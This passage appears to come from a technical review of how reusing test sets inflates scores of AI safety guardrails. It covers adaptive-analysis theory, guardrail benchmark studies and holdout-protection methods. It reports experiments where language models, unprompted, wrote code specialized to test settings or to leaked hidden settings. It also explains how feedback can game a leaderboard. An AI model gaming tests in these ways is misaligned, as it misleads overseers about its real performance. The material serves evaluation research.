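The 60% comes from adding up many small advantages. The score of a random classifier on 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 points. The average distance from 50% is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.26 points. After the reversals, every score is at least 50%, so the classifiers are right on an average of 51.26% of the test prompts.

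For any one test prompt, the expected number of correct votes out of 100 is 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. A tie is 50 votes, which is 1.26 votes, or 0.25 standard deviations, below that average. A normal variable falls above that point about 60% of the time, so the majority is right on about 60% of the test prompts.

The same steps give a general formula, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean:

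measured accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k / (πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

The last approximation holds when k is much smaller than n. The table compares the vote with the best single classifier, before any reversals, on a test of 1,000 prompts.

| Random classifiers scored | Best single classifier | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
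| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

Picking the best of 10,000 useless classifiers raises the test score by 6 points, while combining them by vote gives a nearly perfect score. If the number of classifiers rises from 100 to 10,000, a tester would need about 2.4 times as many prompts to keep the inflation constant when picking the best one, but 100 times as many when combining them by vote.

The analyst in this construction never reads a test prompt and only needs to know whether each score is above or below 50%. The first 100 questions are fixed in advance, so their answers are all reasonably accurate. Only the last question, about the vote, depends on earlier answers.

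A developer who tries 100 small changes to a guardrail and keeps every one that raises the score is doing something similar. The inflation would normally be smaller, because real changes are not random and some of them help.

### How much worse it can get

Hardt and Recht also prove an upper limit on the inflation. An exact score on n items can take only n + 1 values, from 0 to n correct. If the analyst follows a fixed strategy, the scores so far determine the next classifier, so after k scores it must be one of at most (n + 1)^k possible classifiers. The list of possible classifiers doesn't depend on which items are in the test. The bound for questions chosen in advance therefore applies to the whole list, with (n + 1)^k in place of k, and the error is at most on the order of √(k × log(n + 1) / n).

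This matches the construction except for the logarithm, so √(k/n) is close to the true worst case when the analyst sees exact scores. But the guarantee is weak, with a margin of 59 points for 100 scores on 1,000 prompts.

The limit is tighter when the analyst learns less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if k bits (the answers to k yes-or-no questions) can describe everything the analyst has learned from the data, there are only 2^k possible histories to account for. With 100 bits and 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 19 points. The majority vote, which needs 100 bits, gains 10 points, so the worst case for that much feedback is between 10 and about 19 points.

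Guardrails usually choose between two labels, safe and unsafe, and reusing a test set can mislead most when there are only two. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), the worst-case overfitting is on the order of √(k/n) for any task with two labels. With m labels, it is at most about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithms, as long as k is below about n/m.

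### What the hardness results rule out

Instead of reporting exact scores, as assumed so far, the holder could add a little random noise to each answer, which makes it harder for the analyst to learn about particular items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which started the field, showed that with this kind of change the sample size needed for k adaptive questions can, in principle, grow like a power of log k instead of in proportion to k. However, the method that achieves this is too slow to use when items are complex, because its running time is proportional to the number of possible items. Faster methods can answer roughly n² questions from a sample of n items.

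Two later papers showed that fast methods can't do much better than this. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no fast method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what existing fast methods achieve.

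Both proofs describe an analyst who uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample. They borrow a technique for tracing pirated films, in which a company puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. If several customers combine their copies to hide the marks, the company can still identify at least one of them. The items in the sample correspond to the customers. Any accurate answer reveals something about which items the holder used, and after enough answers the analyst has identified nearly all of them. The analyst can then ask a question on which the sample is badly unrepresentative, and the holder will get it wrong.

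The results depend on several assumptions:

- **One-way functions exist.** These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The analyst uses encryption to prevent the holder from learning anything from the questions themselves.
- **There are very many possible items.** If there were few, a large sample would contain nearly all of them in the right proportions, and every answer would be accurate. Text prompts easily meet this condition.
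- **The method must work for every population and every analyst.** That includes an analyst who already knows the population and is trying to cause an error.

Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that drops the first assumption and applies even if the holder has unlimited computing power. It requires each item to be about n² bits long. For a test of 1,000 prompts, that is about a million bits each, far longer than most prompts.

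*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) criticizes the last assumption, because an analyst who knows the whole population has little reason to ask questions about it. The paper proves a similar limit for an analyst without that knowledge, but the analyst is still a deliberate attacker, and the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible.

For guardrail benchmarks, the hardness results matter less than the majority vote. With 1,000 prompts, n² is a million questions, and few developers will score a million versions of a guardrail. The results rule out a fast method that would keep a benchmark accurate forever, no matter who uses it, but they don't show that a benchmark becomes useless after a few hundred ordinary uses.

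### When a program can recognize test items

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this theory to AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep whichever version scores higher. The paper first proves an upper bound for limited feedback. If the system has received k bits of feedback from a test with N items, then with probability at least 1 − β the true score is no more than r below the measured one, where

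r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

and B is the range of possible scores. This is the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues in another form, and it holds whatever strategy the system uses.

The paper also proves a lower bound, which shows that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score if the program can recognize test items. Suppose a program can sort items into m groups that are equally common in the population, and can raise or lower its score on any group by σ. The system then proceeds in three steps:

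1. Arrange the groups in pairs. For each pair, submit a program that does better on one group and worse on the other, and ask whether it scores at least as well as an unmodified program.
2. Use each answer to work out which group in the pair has more items in this particular test.
3. Submit a final program that does better on the larger group of every pair and worse on the smaller.

The final program is no better than the original in the population, where the groups are equally common. But if m is at most N/4, its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8) × √(m/N) on average. Gallego checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

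With 48 test items, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six comparisons are guaranteed to add about 3 points out of 100 on average, and in simulations they added about 14. σ reaches its maximum, half the score range, only when the program starts at 50%. A guardrail that is already 90% accurate can gain at most 10 points on any group, so the simulated gain would shrink to about 3 points with the same groups and test size.

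Gallego's experiments show that language models can produce programs of this kind without being told to cheat. Three models wrote code for graphics chips in 22 tasks, and an automated loop kept each new version that ran faster on a few test settings. In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on those settings. In 16 of those cases (30%), the gain did not carry over to a setting the loop had never used.

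Gallego attributes nine of these failures to programs specialized for the tested settings and two to errors in code that the tests never ran. Three more programs relied on statistical features of the test data, and in the other two cases the hardware left no room for improvement. In one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special path for polynomials of degree 2, which every test setting used. The program ran eight times as fast as the original on those settings but 10% slower on degree 3.

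The 30% also leaves out four programs that count as successes because they passed the final test, but that contained code written specifically for the setting reserved for it. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed that setting. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran these tasks, the models stopped writing code for the hidden setting in every case that had depended on the disclosure. The speed of one model's program on the hidden setting fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.7 times.

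These experiments are good evidence that selecting programs by their test scores can produce programs that recognize the test, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere. Each model attempted each task only once, and each task had only about three test settings, which the programs could identify directly. The loop also returned detailed results instead of single bits. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds would take about 530 test settings with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the feedback the models received.

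### Why a memory makes recognition easy

A guardrail with a memory can recognize test items by design. Chang and colleagues' guardrail and the MAAG system described in *From static to adaptive* (2025) both judge a prompt by the most similar examples in memory. Either system could group prompts by the stored example they most resemble, and changing the entries would change the verdicts on each group. This comes close to the condition in Gallego's lower bound, although the groups would not be exactly equal in size.

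A guardrail should recognize a template it has seen before. In Gallego's experiments, one program had a separate path for every permitted setting, but each path was equally well tuned, and the program's gain carried over. A guardrail's score is inflated when it has learned something true of the test prompts but not of other prompts from the same families.

Gallego also proves a partial converse: a program that can only recognize a limited list of exact values gains little if every value is rare in the population. This result doesn't appear to protect guardrails that learn during a test, even though any exact prompt is rare. The proof appears to need a list fixed before anyone drew the test items, but a memory filled during a test contains exactly those items, however rare each one is.

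The inflation from exact storage is easy to calculate. If a guardrail has true accuracy a, and it has stored a share s of the test prompts at random with their correct labels, its expected score on a repeat of the test is s + (1 − s) × a. The inflation is therefore

s × (1 − a)

Storing a fifth of the test prompts inflates the score of a guardrail with 70% accuracy by 6 points, and storing all of them inflates it by 30 points. A larger test doesn't reduce this inflation if the guardrail stores the same share of the prompts, whereas inflation from scores alone shrinks as the test grows.

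### Which routes the theorems cover

A test set can influence an adaptive guardrail by three routes, and the theorems treat them very differently.

| Route | What passes from the test to the guardrail | Do the theorems limit the inflation? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from test items | The prompts, often with correct labels | Only if the guardrail keeps very little of what it learned |
| Learning from scores | Results that shape the next version | Yes, on the order of √(k/n) for exact scores |
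| Selection by developers | The choice of which finished version to release | Yes, on the order of √(log k / n) if nobody used the test to make the versions |

The theory is mainly about **learning from scores**. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that improve themselves and gives a guarantee that holds under two conditions. The test set must be independent of everything that shaped the system before self-improvement began, and after that it may influence the system only through decisions to accept or reject a change. A guardrail breaks the first condition if it is built on a language model that was trained on the public jailbreak benchmark used to test it, and the second if it learns from the test prompts.

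**Selection by developers**, such as the release threshold in the Sangfor system, can inflate a score even when every round uses fresh data, as Sun and colleagues point out. In practice it often accompanies learning from scores, as when a team scores several versions, releases the best, and starts the next round from it. The adaptive bound is the appropriate one for calculating a margin for such a process.

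**Learning from test items** makes most of the theorems inapplicable, because they assume that the items stay hidden. The result on progressive validation allows a system to learn from test items, but only if they are drawn independently and the system scores each one before learning from it. Its guarantee doesn't apply when the system meets the same item again.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that train machine learning models, first showing them only validation scores and then the validation examples too. On eight datasets, agents that received only scores showed no sign of overfitting, even after several hundred rounds on some tasks. The researchers then gave agents the examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. The validation score reached a new high 102 times, and 38 of those highs were more than 10% better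 than the score on data the agents had never seen. In many cases the agents had trained on the validation examples. The researchers also changed the instructions and, for several tasks, used smaller validation sets or wrong labels that rewarded memorization, so the difference isn't due to access alone. But it fits the theory, in which scores reveal far less than the examples do.

One of their bounds does extend to a system that reads the test items. If the system passes on nothing from the test except a message of at most L tokens (words or pieces of words), and everything else about the final model is independent of the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ its score is within

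√(((L + 1) × ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of the truth, where V is the number of possible tokens. This holds however closely the system studied the items, because there are only so many short messages it could have written.

For a guardrail, the message could be a written rule. With one 20-token rule, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and δ at 5%, the margin is about 11 points on a test of 10,000 prompts and 34 points on a test of 1,000. With 100 such rules, the formula gives no useful guarantee at either size. A memory like MAAG's, which stores a record of the model's internal activity for each prompt, can hold far more information about the test than those 100 rules.

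## How large is the inflation in practice?

Measured gaps between reported scores and scores on fresh data range from almost zero to more than 50 percentage points. The size of the gap depends largely on how different the fresh data are and on whether the system could learn from the test items or only from scores. The most reassuring results come from image classifiers and prediction contests. The few comparisons for guardrails show larger gaps, but most of them don't separate inflation from a change in prompt difficulty.

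### Two cases where reuse did little harm

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. They scored each new model on the same 50,000 test pictures and built on the designs that did well, which could easily have inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a new test. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr and paying online workers to confirm the labels. Then they ran dozens of existing classifiers on both tests.

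Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet pictures. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, it fell by 3 to 15 points. The pattern across models suggests that something other than reuse of the old tests caused these drops. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test, newer models' lead over older ones would have shrunk on the new one. Instead, the ranking of the models barely changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7.

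The most likely cause is that the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that each picture matched its label. Classifiers scored about 12 points lower on the main version of the new test than on the original, but about 2 points higher on average on a version built from pictures that nearly all workers recognized. The choice of pictures could therefore move accuracy by about 14 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that noise in the workers' votes had made the main version harder than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

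Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, allows a cleaner comparison. A typical contest splits its test data into a public part and a private part. Contestants can submit repeatedly and see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 contests and found little sign of substantial inflation.

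The exceptions mostly had small test sets, or public and private parts that were not random halves of the same data. In one contest, the test items were about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. A test of 4,000 attacks from seven families would have the same weakness.

In theory, 1,000 useless classifiers can combine into one that scores 79% on 1,000 prompts. One reason so much reuse did so little harm in practice is that people mostly try ideas that have some chance of working. Another is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If two guardrails are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they disagree on 18% of prompts, and the difference measured between them on 1,000 prompts will typically be off by 1.3 points. If they disagree on only 4% of prompts,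 the typical error is 0.6 points, so luck adds less to the score of whichever one is chosen.

### Why the same may not hold for guardrails that learn

Kaggle contestants could not see the correct labels of the test items. ImageNet researchers could see them but by convention didn't train on the test pictures. An adaptive guardrail that learns during its test does train on the test items, so these studies provide little evidence of how much its score will rise.

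Both studies also used fresh data of the same kind as the original. The private half of a Kaggle test normally comes from the same source as the public half, and the new ImageNet pictures show the same 1,000 kinds of object as the old ones. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be new prompts from known attack families. Neither study tested anything like a new family, and the ImageNet classifiers lost more than 10 points even on pictures that differed only slightly from the old ones.

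### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The guardrails did not change during testing, so any inflation would have to come from their earlier training, which may have included the public prompts or similar ones. The table gives accuracy for the nine guardrails in Young's main comparison. The last column is an estimate for harmful prompts alone. It assumes that each guardrail handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets, and it could be off by several points.

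| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
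| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |

The two gaps differ because harmless prompts make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point gap unrelated to contamination. The tenth guardrail, a community version of Llama Guard, came close to this, catching only 4.5% of harmful prompts. Its gap was about 31 points, according to a chart in the paper.

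LlamaGuard-3-8B has a gap of 26 points overall but only about 3 on harmful prompts, because it missed most of them in both sets. For Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model, which had the highest scores on the public set, the gap is just as large on harmful prompts alone. The ranking changed a lot, unlike in the ImageNet study. Qwen3Guard came first of the nine on public prompts and fifth on new ones.

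Young suggests that developers may have trained some guardrails on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the comparison can't prove it. The new prompts also often put the request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or academic research, while many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful. Young wrote the new prompts using styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The best guardrail caught only 25% of the requests framed as corporate business.

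Some of the new prompts may not need to be blocked. One of Young's examples, "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", is a reasonable question from anyone who trains staff. The people who labeled the prompts agreed closely with each other, but a guardrail's developers could reasonably disagree with them. If so, part of the gap reflects different definitions of harm.

Other results in the study are also hard to explain by contamination alone. On average, the ten guardrails got 57% of jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023 wrong, even though these had been public for at least two years. On requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, the error rate was between 9% and 28%, depending on the category. If developers had trained on everything public, the old jailbreaks should have been easy for the guardrails too. Developers may have trained on only some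 collections, or the plain requests in JailbreakBench may be easier to recognize.

A fairer test would follow the ImageNet study and use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. Any remaining gap in scores would then be mostly inflation. From Young's data, we can conclude only that the top three guardrails do much worse on professionally framed requests than their public scores suggest, probably in part because those requests are both harder and less familiar.

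Accuracy on new prompts, reported separately for harmful and harmless ones, is more useful than the gap between the two scores. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small this gap is, which I think would be a mistake because a guardrail that is equally bad on both sets has no gap. The two guardrails with the smallest gaps caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

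### GuardNet and the choice of threshold

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guardrail from the company Quickium that combines three neural networks. Its F1 score was 92% on 50 prompts the company generated with a language model and 71% on the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. The 21-point difference is hard to interpret, mainly because of how the researchers set the threshold.

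GuardNet gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. On the company's 50 prompts, F1 was 77% with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 92% with a threshold of 0.65. Neves and colleagues say in one place that the 92% was the best result from trying many thresholds on those same 50 prompts, and in another that they set the threshold on separate data. They had also used the 50 prompts to compare a series of earlier versions. Choosing the threshold and comparing versions on these prompts probably both inflated the 92% figure.

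The 71% also depends on having seen the answers, because it is the best F1 that any threshold gave on the 200 requests. An operator would have had to choose a threshold without the answers, so a blind score would be 71% or lower. At the best threshold, 0.80, GuardNet blocked 85% of the harmful requests and 53% of the harmless ones. Half of the 200 requests are harmful, so blocking everything would have given an F1 of 67%.

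AUROC avoids the threshold problem. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. GuardNet's AUROC was 95% on the company's prompts and 75% on JailbreakBench. The choice of threshold can't explain this 20-point gap, but selection among versions and a change in the type of prompt could both contribute to it.

The same study reports a larger fall for another guardrail, protectai-v2, from an F1 of 100% on the company's prompts to zero on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence that it had memorized public attacks, but the zero shows that the guardrail was unsuited to this test more than it shows inflation. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a text to take control of a model, whereas the JailbreakBench requests are plain questions about harmful subjects. The zero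 also depends on the threshold, because the guardrail flagged almost nothing. Its AUROC on JailbreakBench was 60%, so its scores still separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat better than chance, and a low enough threshold would have raised its F1 to at least 67%.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which Neves and colleagues also cite, has a design closer to what is needed. It compared the usual random split of the data with a test that leaves out one whole dataset at a time. Leaving out a dataset resembles leaving out an attack family, because most datasets have their own style of attack. The random split inflated AUROC by up to 8.4 points.

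### Known attacks and altered attacks

The 2024 test by Peng and colleagues described earlier shows how much protection guardrails lose when attackers alter a known technique. The guardrails learned from one example of each attack strategy. In the best method, a language model turned each example into about 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful requests. The researchers then trained Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless prompts as it had before this training.

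The update sharply cut attack success for both known and altered strategies, but less for altered ones. Out of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before the update, about 4 would still work if they used a known strategy and about 64 if they used an altered one. An operator who used the result for known strategies to predict the result for altered ones would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of 16.

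The size of the difference depended on how the guardrail learned. Some of the simpler methods, such as text patterns written by a language model, did well on the known strategies, but their performance fell much more on the altered ones. Training on generated attacks held up best. Without any generated attacks, the trained guardrail let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both tests. With 1,000 per strategy, it let through about 1.3%.

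This is the best-designed guardrail comparison of the group, because it tested the same system against both kinds of attack. It is weaker on harmless prompts, because the researchers took them from WildChat for both training and testing. They note that this probably helped keep refusals low.

The altered attacks also still resembled the training examples. One strategy hid requests in a document or program for the model to complete, and its altered version used a paragraph of text. Another gave the model many examples of harmful answers, and its altered version gave even more. The researchers never withheld a whole strategy from training, so the factor of sixteen measures how much protection the guardrail loses when attackers modify a known technique. The loss would probably be larger for an unrelated technique.

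### Learned skills that only partly carry over

Research on self-improving AI agents provides more evidence. These agents keep their model weights fixed and store what they learn as notes, rules or code, much as some adaptive guardrails do. Their tasks differ from those of guardrails, but rules that fit past cases too closely cause the same problem for both.

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six ways of writing "skills", which are instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. One method wrote a skill once, and the other five revised it after seeing how the agent did on training tasks. The researchers then tested the final skills on new tasks of the same kind, such as editing other spreadsheets or fixing bugs in other programs. They measured every gain against the same agent with no skill, so harder test tasks could not by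 themselves produce a gap between the gains on training tasks and the gains on new ones.

Of the 36 results, 21 showed a gain on the training tasks. Only five of these kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Their published scores give an average gain of 8.4 points on the training tasks and 4.5 on the new ones, so a little over half carried over. The share varied widely by subject:

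| Benchmark | Average gain on training tasks | Average gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet editing | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Fixing software bugs | 7.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Health questions | 7.2 points | 6.7 points |

The health result is surprising because its test questions came from medical specialties that the skills weren't trained on. The spreadsheet tasks looked more like the training tasks but lost two thirds of the gain. Evidently, how different new tasks look from the training tasks doesn't reliably predict how much of the gain will carry over.

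One skill instructed an agent to create a summary file when the task required one. An edit extended this instruction to every task, which raised the success rate by 5 points in training but lowered it by 5 points on new tasks. A guardrail could become too broad in the same way if an edit changed "block this kind of story when it hides a request for a weapon" to "block this kind of story".

Individual results in this study are unreliable because the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task changed most scores by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Piao and colleagues also introduced a competing method in the study, which gave them some incentive to find that existing ones overfit. But the overall pattern is more reliable, because it is based on many comparisons and they withheld the test tasks until each method's final skill had been selected.

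### Repairing failures without learning much from them

Adaptive guardrails usually learn from failures, such as an attack that got through. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents can learn from failed attempts alone, without scores or correct answers. They ran ten language models with three learning methods in four environments, including a simulated household and an online shop. Each model received mostly tasks that it had already failed three times.

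After each update, the researchers let the agent retry the task it had just learned from and tested it on a fixed set of new tasks. Agents solved some of the old tasks on the retry but rarely improved on the new ones. On four websites in one of the environments, they solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, while most did no better on new tasks than before. On a discussion site, one model solved 11% of the tasks it had failed, while its success rate on new tasks fell from 56% to 48%. That is a difference of only two tasks out of 27, so the general pattern matters more than any one result.

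Because a retry can also succeed by luck, the fairest check in the study compares agents with and without stored experience on the same tasks. In five such comparisons, people removed every stored lesson that was wrong. Agents with only correct lessons succeeded on retry at somewhat more of the tasks they had failed, but in four of the five comparisons they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues found that even correct lessons were often tied to the details of one task.

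Learning from successful attempts led to larger gains on new tasks. Guardrails may be better placed than these agents to learn from failures. A failed shopping task doesn't show what the agent should have done, but a label on a missed attack gives the guardrail the right verdict. It must still identify which feature of the prompt made it an attack. A guardrail that picks the wrong feature can block the same prompt next time without learning anything useful about others.

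### How far improvements travel

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how gains change as tests move further from the training tasks. Agents practiced on simple games and were then tested on new rounds of the same game, harder rounds, and other games. The study covered 18 combinations of three learning methods and six games.

Performance improved in 16 of the 18 combinations on new rounds at the same difficulty. By a count from the published scores, it improved in 14 on harder rounds and in nine on a different game that required the same main ability, such as planning. Only one method was tested on games that required a different ability, and performance improved in five of eight cases. The method that did best on the most familiar tasks was not always the best on less familiar ones.

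Most tests of guardrails that learn use new prompts from known families, so they correspond to the new rounds in this ladder. A claim about new families corresponds to a different game. The share of improved results fell from 89% on new rounds to 50% on a different game, but these counts ignore the size of each gain, and two of the games had only five fixed tasks each. Xu and colleagues also found that results fell on repeated rounds in eight of 18 combinations, so learning from a round does not guarantee a higher score when it is repeated.

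Gains sometimes carry over well to new tasks. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, let language models rewrite the code that runs them, using tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the four models ended about 5 points higher on tasks they had never practiced on, while a weaker one ended below its starting point. Using each practice task only once probably helped, because a fix that worked for just one task could not raise the score in a later round.

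### The measured gaps side by side

None of these studies directly measures the inflation of an adaptive guardrail. That would require scoring the same guardrail twice, on the attack stream it learned from and on sealed attack families it had not been trained on. Several studies come close. Peng and colleagues tested a guardrail, but only on altered versions of known attacks. Sangfor scored its guardrail before and after training on each threat, but had chosen those threats because the guardrail missed them. Dong and colleagues compared a stream with held-out tasks, but they tested a language model with a memory, and the held-out tasks were of the same kind as those in the stream.

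| Study | What it compares | Result | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Image classifiers on the old ImageNet test and a new one | 11 to 14 points lower on the new test | Slightly harder pictures |
| Roelofs and colleagues | Public and private scores in Kaggle contests | Little difference in most contests | Small or uneven test sets in the exceptions |
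| Young | Fixed guardrails on public and newly written prompts | 6.5 to 57.2 points lower on new prompts | Different styles of attack, fewer harmless prompts, disputed labels |
| Neves and colleagues | GuardNet on its maker's prompts and on JailbreakBench | AUROC 20 points lower on JailbreakBench | A different type of prompt |
| Peng and colleagues | An updated guardrail on known and altered attacks | About 16 times as many formerly successful attacks still work when altered | Alterations may differ in difficulty |
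| Dong and colleagues | The gain from a memory on a stream and on held-out tasks | 16 points on the stream, none on held-out tasks | Different tasks in the two sets |
| Piao and colleagues | Gains from learned skills on training tasks and new ones | 8.4 points in training, 4.5 on new tasks | Chance, with at most 40 test tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Retries of failed tasks and attempts at new ones | Some failures repaired, little or no gain on new tasks | Lucky retries |
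| Xu and colleagues | Learning agents on new rounds of a game and on a similar game | 16 of 18 improve on new rounds, nine of 18 on the other game | Few tasks in some games |

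## Can a test set be reused safely?

A test set stays useful longer if the person who holds it limits what developers learn from it. Statisticians have designed several procedures for this, which can be run by a benchmark operator or a release gatekeeper, the person who approves a company's updates. In each procedure, developers never see the test set and learn less than their exact score.

### Thresholdout

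Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for a developer who can use the training data freely but can query the holdout only through an operator. The operator first sets a threshold, say 4 percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the holdout may correct a misleading training score. For each version the developer submits, the operator then takes these steps:

1. Score the version on the training data and on the holdout.
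2. Check whether the two scores differ by more than the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, report the training score.
4. If they do, report the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose a guardrail gets 94% of the training prompts and 92% of the holdout prompts right. The operator reports 94%. The developer could have calculated that number alone, so they learn only that the holdout score is close to it. If the next version gets 99% and 90%, the operator reports something like 90.4% and uses one unit of the budget.

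Replacing one prompt in a holdout of 1,000 changes the exact score by at most 0.1 points, and with enough noise added to the score, the developer can't detect the change. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the developer from fitting a guardrail to the holdout's prompts, because the developer can't tell which prompts are in it.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout and 50% on fresh data.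 When the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted it, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold they set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The formal guarantee covers m questions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the developer has submitted B versions with misleading training scores, where B is the budget. Ignoring a small logarithmic factor, the holdout needs a size on the order of

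√B × ln(m/β) / τ²

Extra questions therefore add little to the number of holdout items needed, while misleading training scores add more. But the constants are so large that, by the explicit formula in the proof, answering 100 questions to within 5 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, takes about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones. The theorem is a guide to how the required holdout size grows, and the evidence that Thresholdout works at realistic sizes comes from simulations.

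Thresholdout also works poorly for some adaptive guardrails. A guardrail that remembers its training attacks will score close to 100% on them, so nearly every question will use up some of the budget. The operator can avoid this by computing the first score on a separate development set, since the proof doesn't require training data.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler procedure, based on the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. The operator sets a margin. If a submission's error rate is lower than the published best by more than the margin, the operator publishes the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the operator leaves the published best unchanged.

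Suppose a developer submits five versions of a guardrail and the margin is 1 point:

| Submission | Error on the hidden test | Error needed for a new score | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | Any | 15% |
| 2 | 14.4% | Below 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.7% | Below 14% | 13% |
| 4 | 12.2% | Below 12% | 13% |
| 5 | 11.6% | Below 12% | 12% |

The fourth version did slightly better than the third, but the developer sees 13%, the same score they would see for a useless version. The published score can change at most 14 times after the first submission, however many versions the developer submits.

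The Ladder blocks the coin-flip construction described earlier because the majority vote needs feedback on every random classifier, and the Ladder gives feedback only when a classifier sets a new record. Even with no minimum margin for a record, 1,000 random classifiers would set only seven or eight on average. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. It greatly inflated scores on a leaderboard that rounded to five decimal places, as Kaggle did at the time, but barely affected the Ladder.

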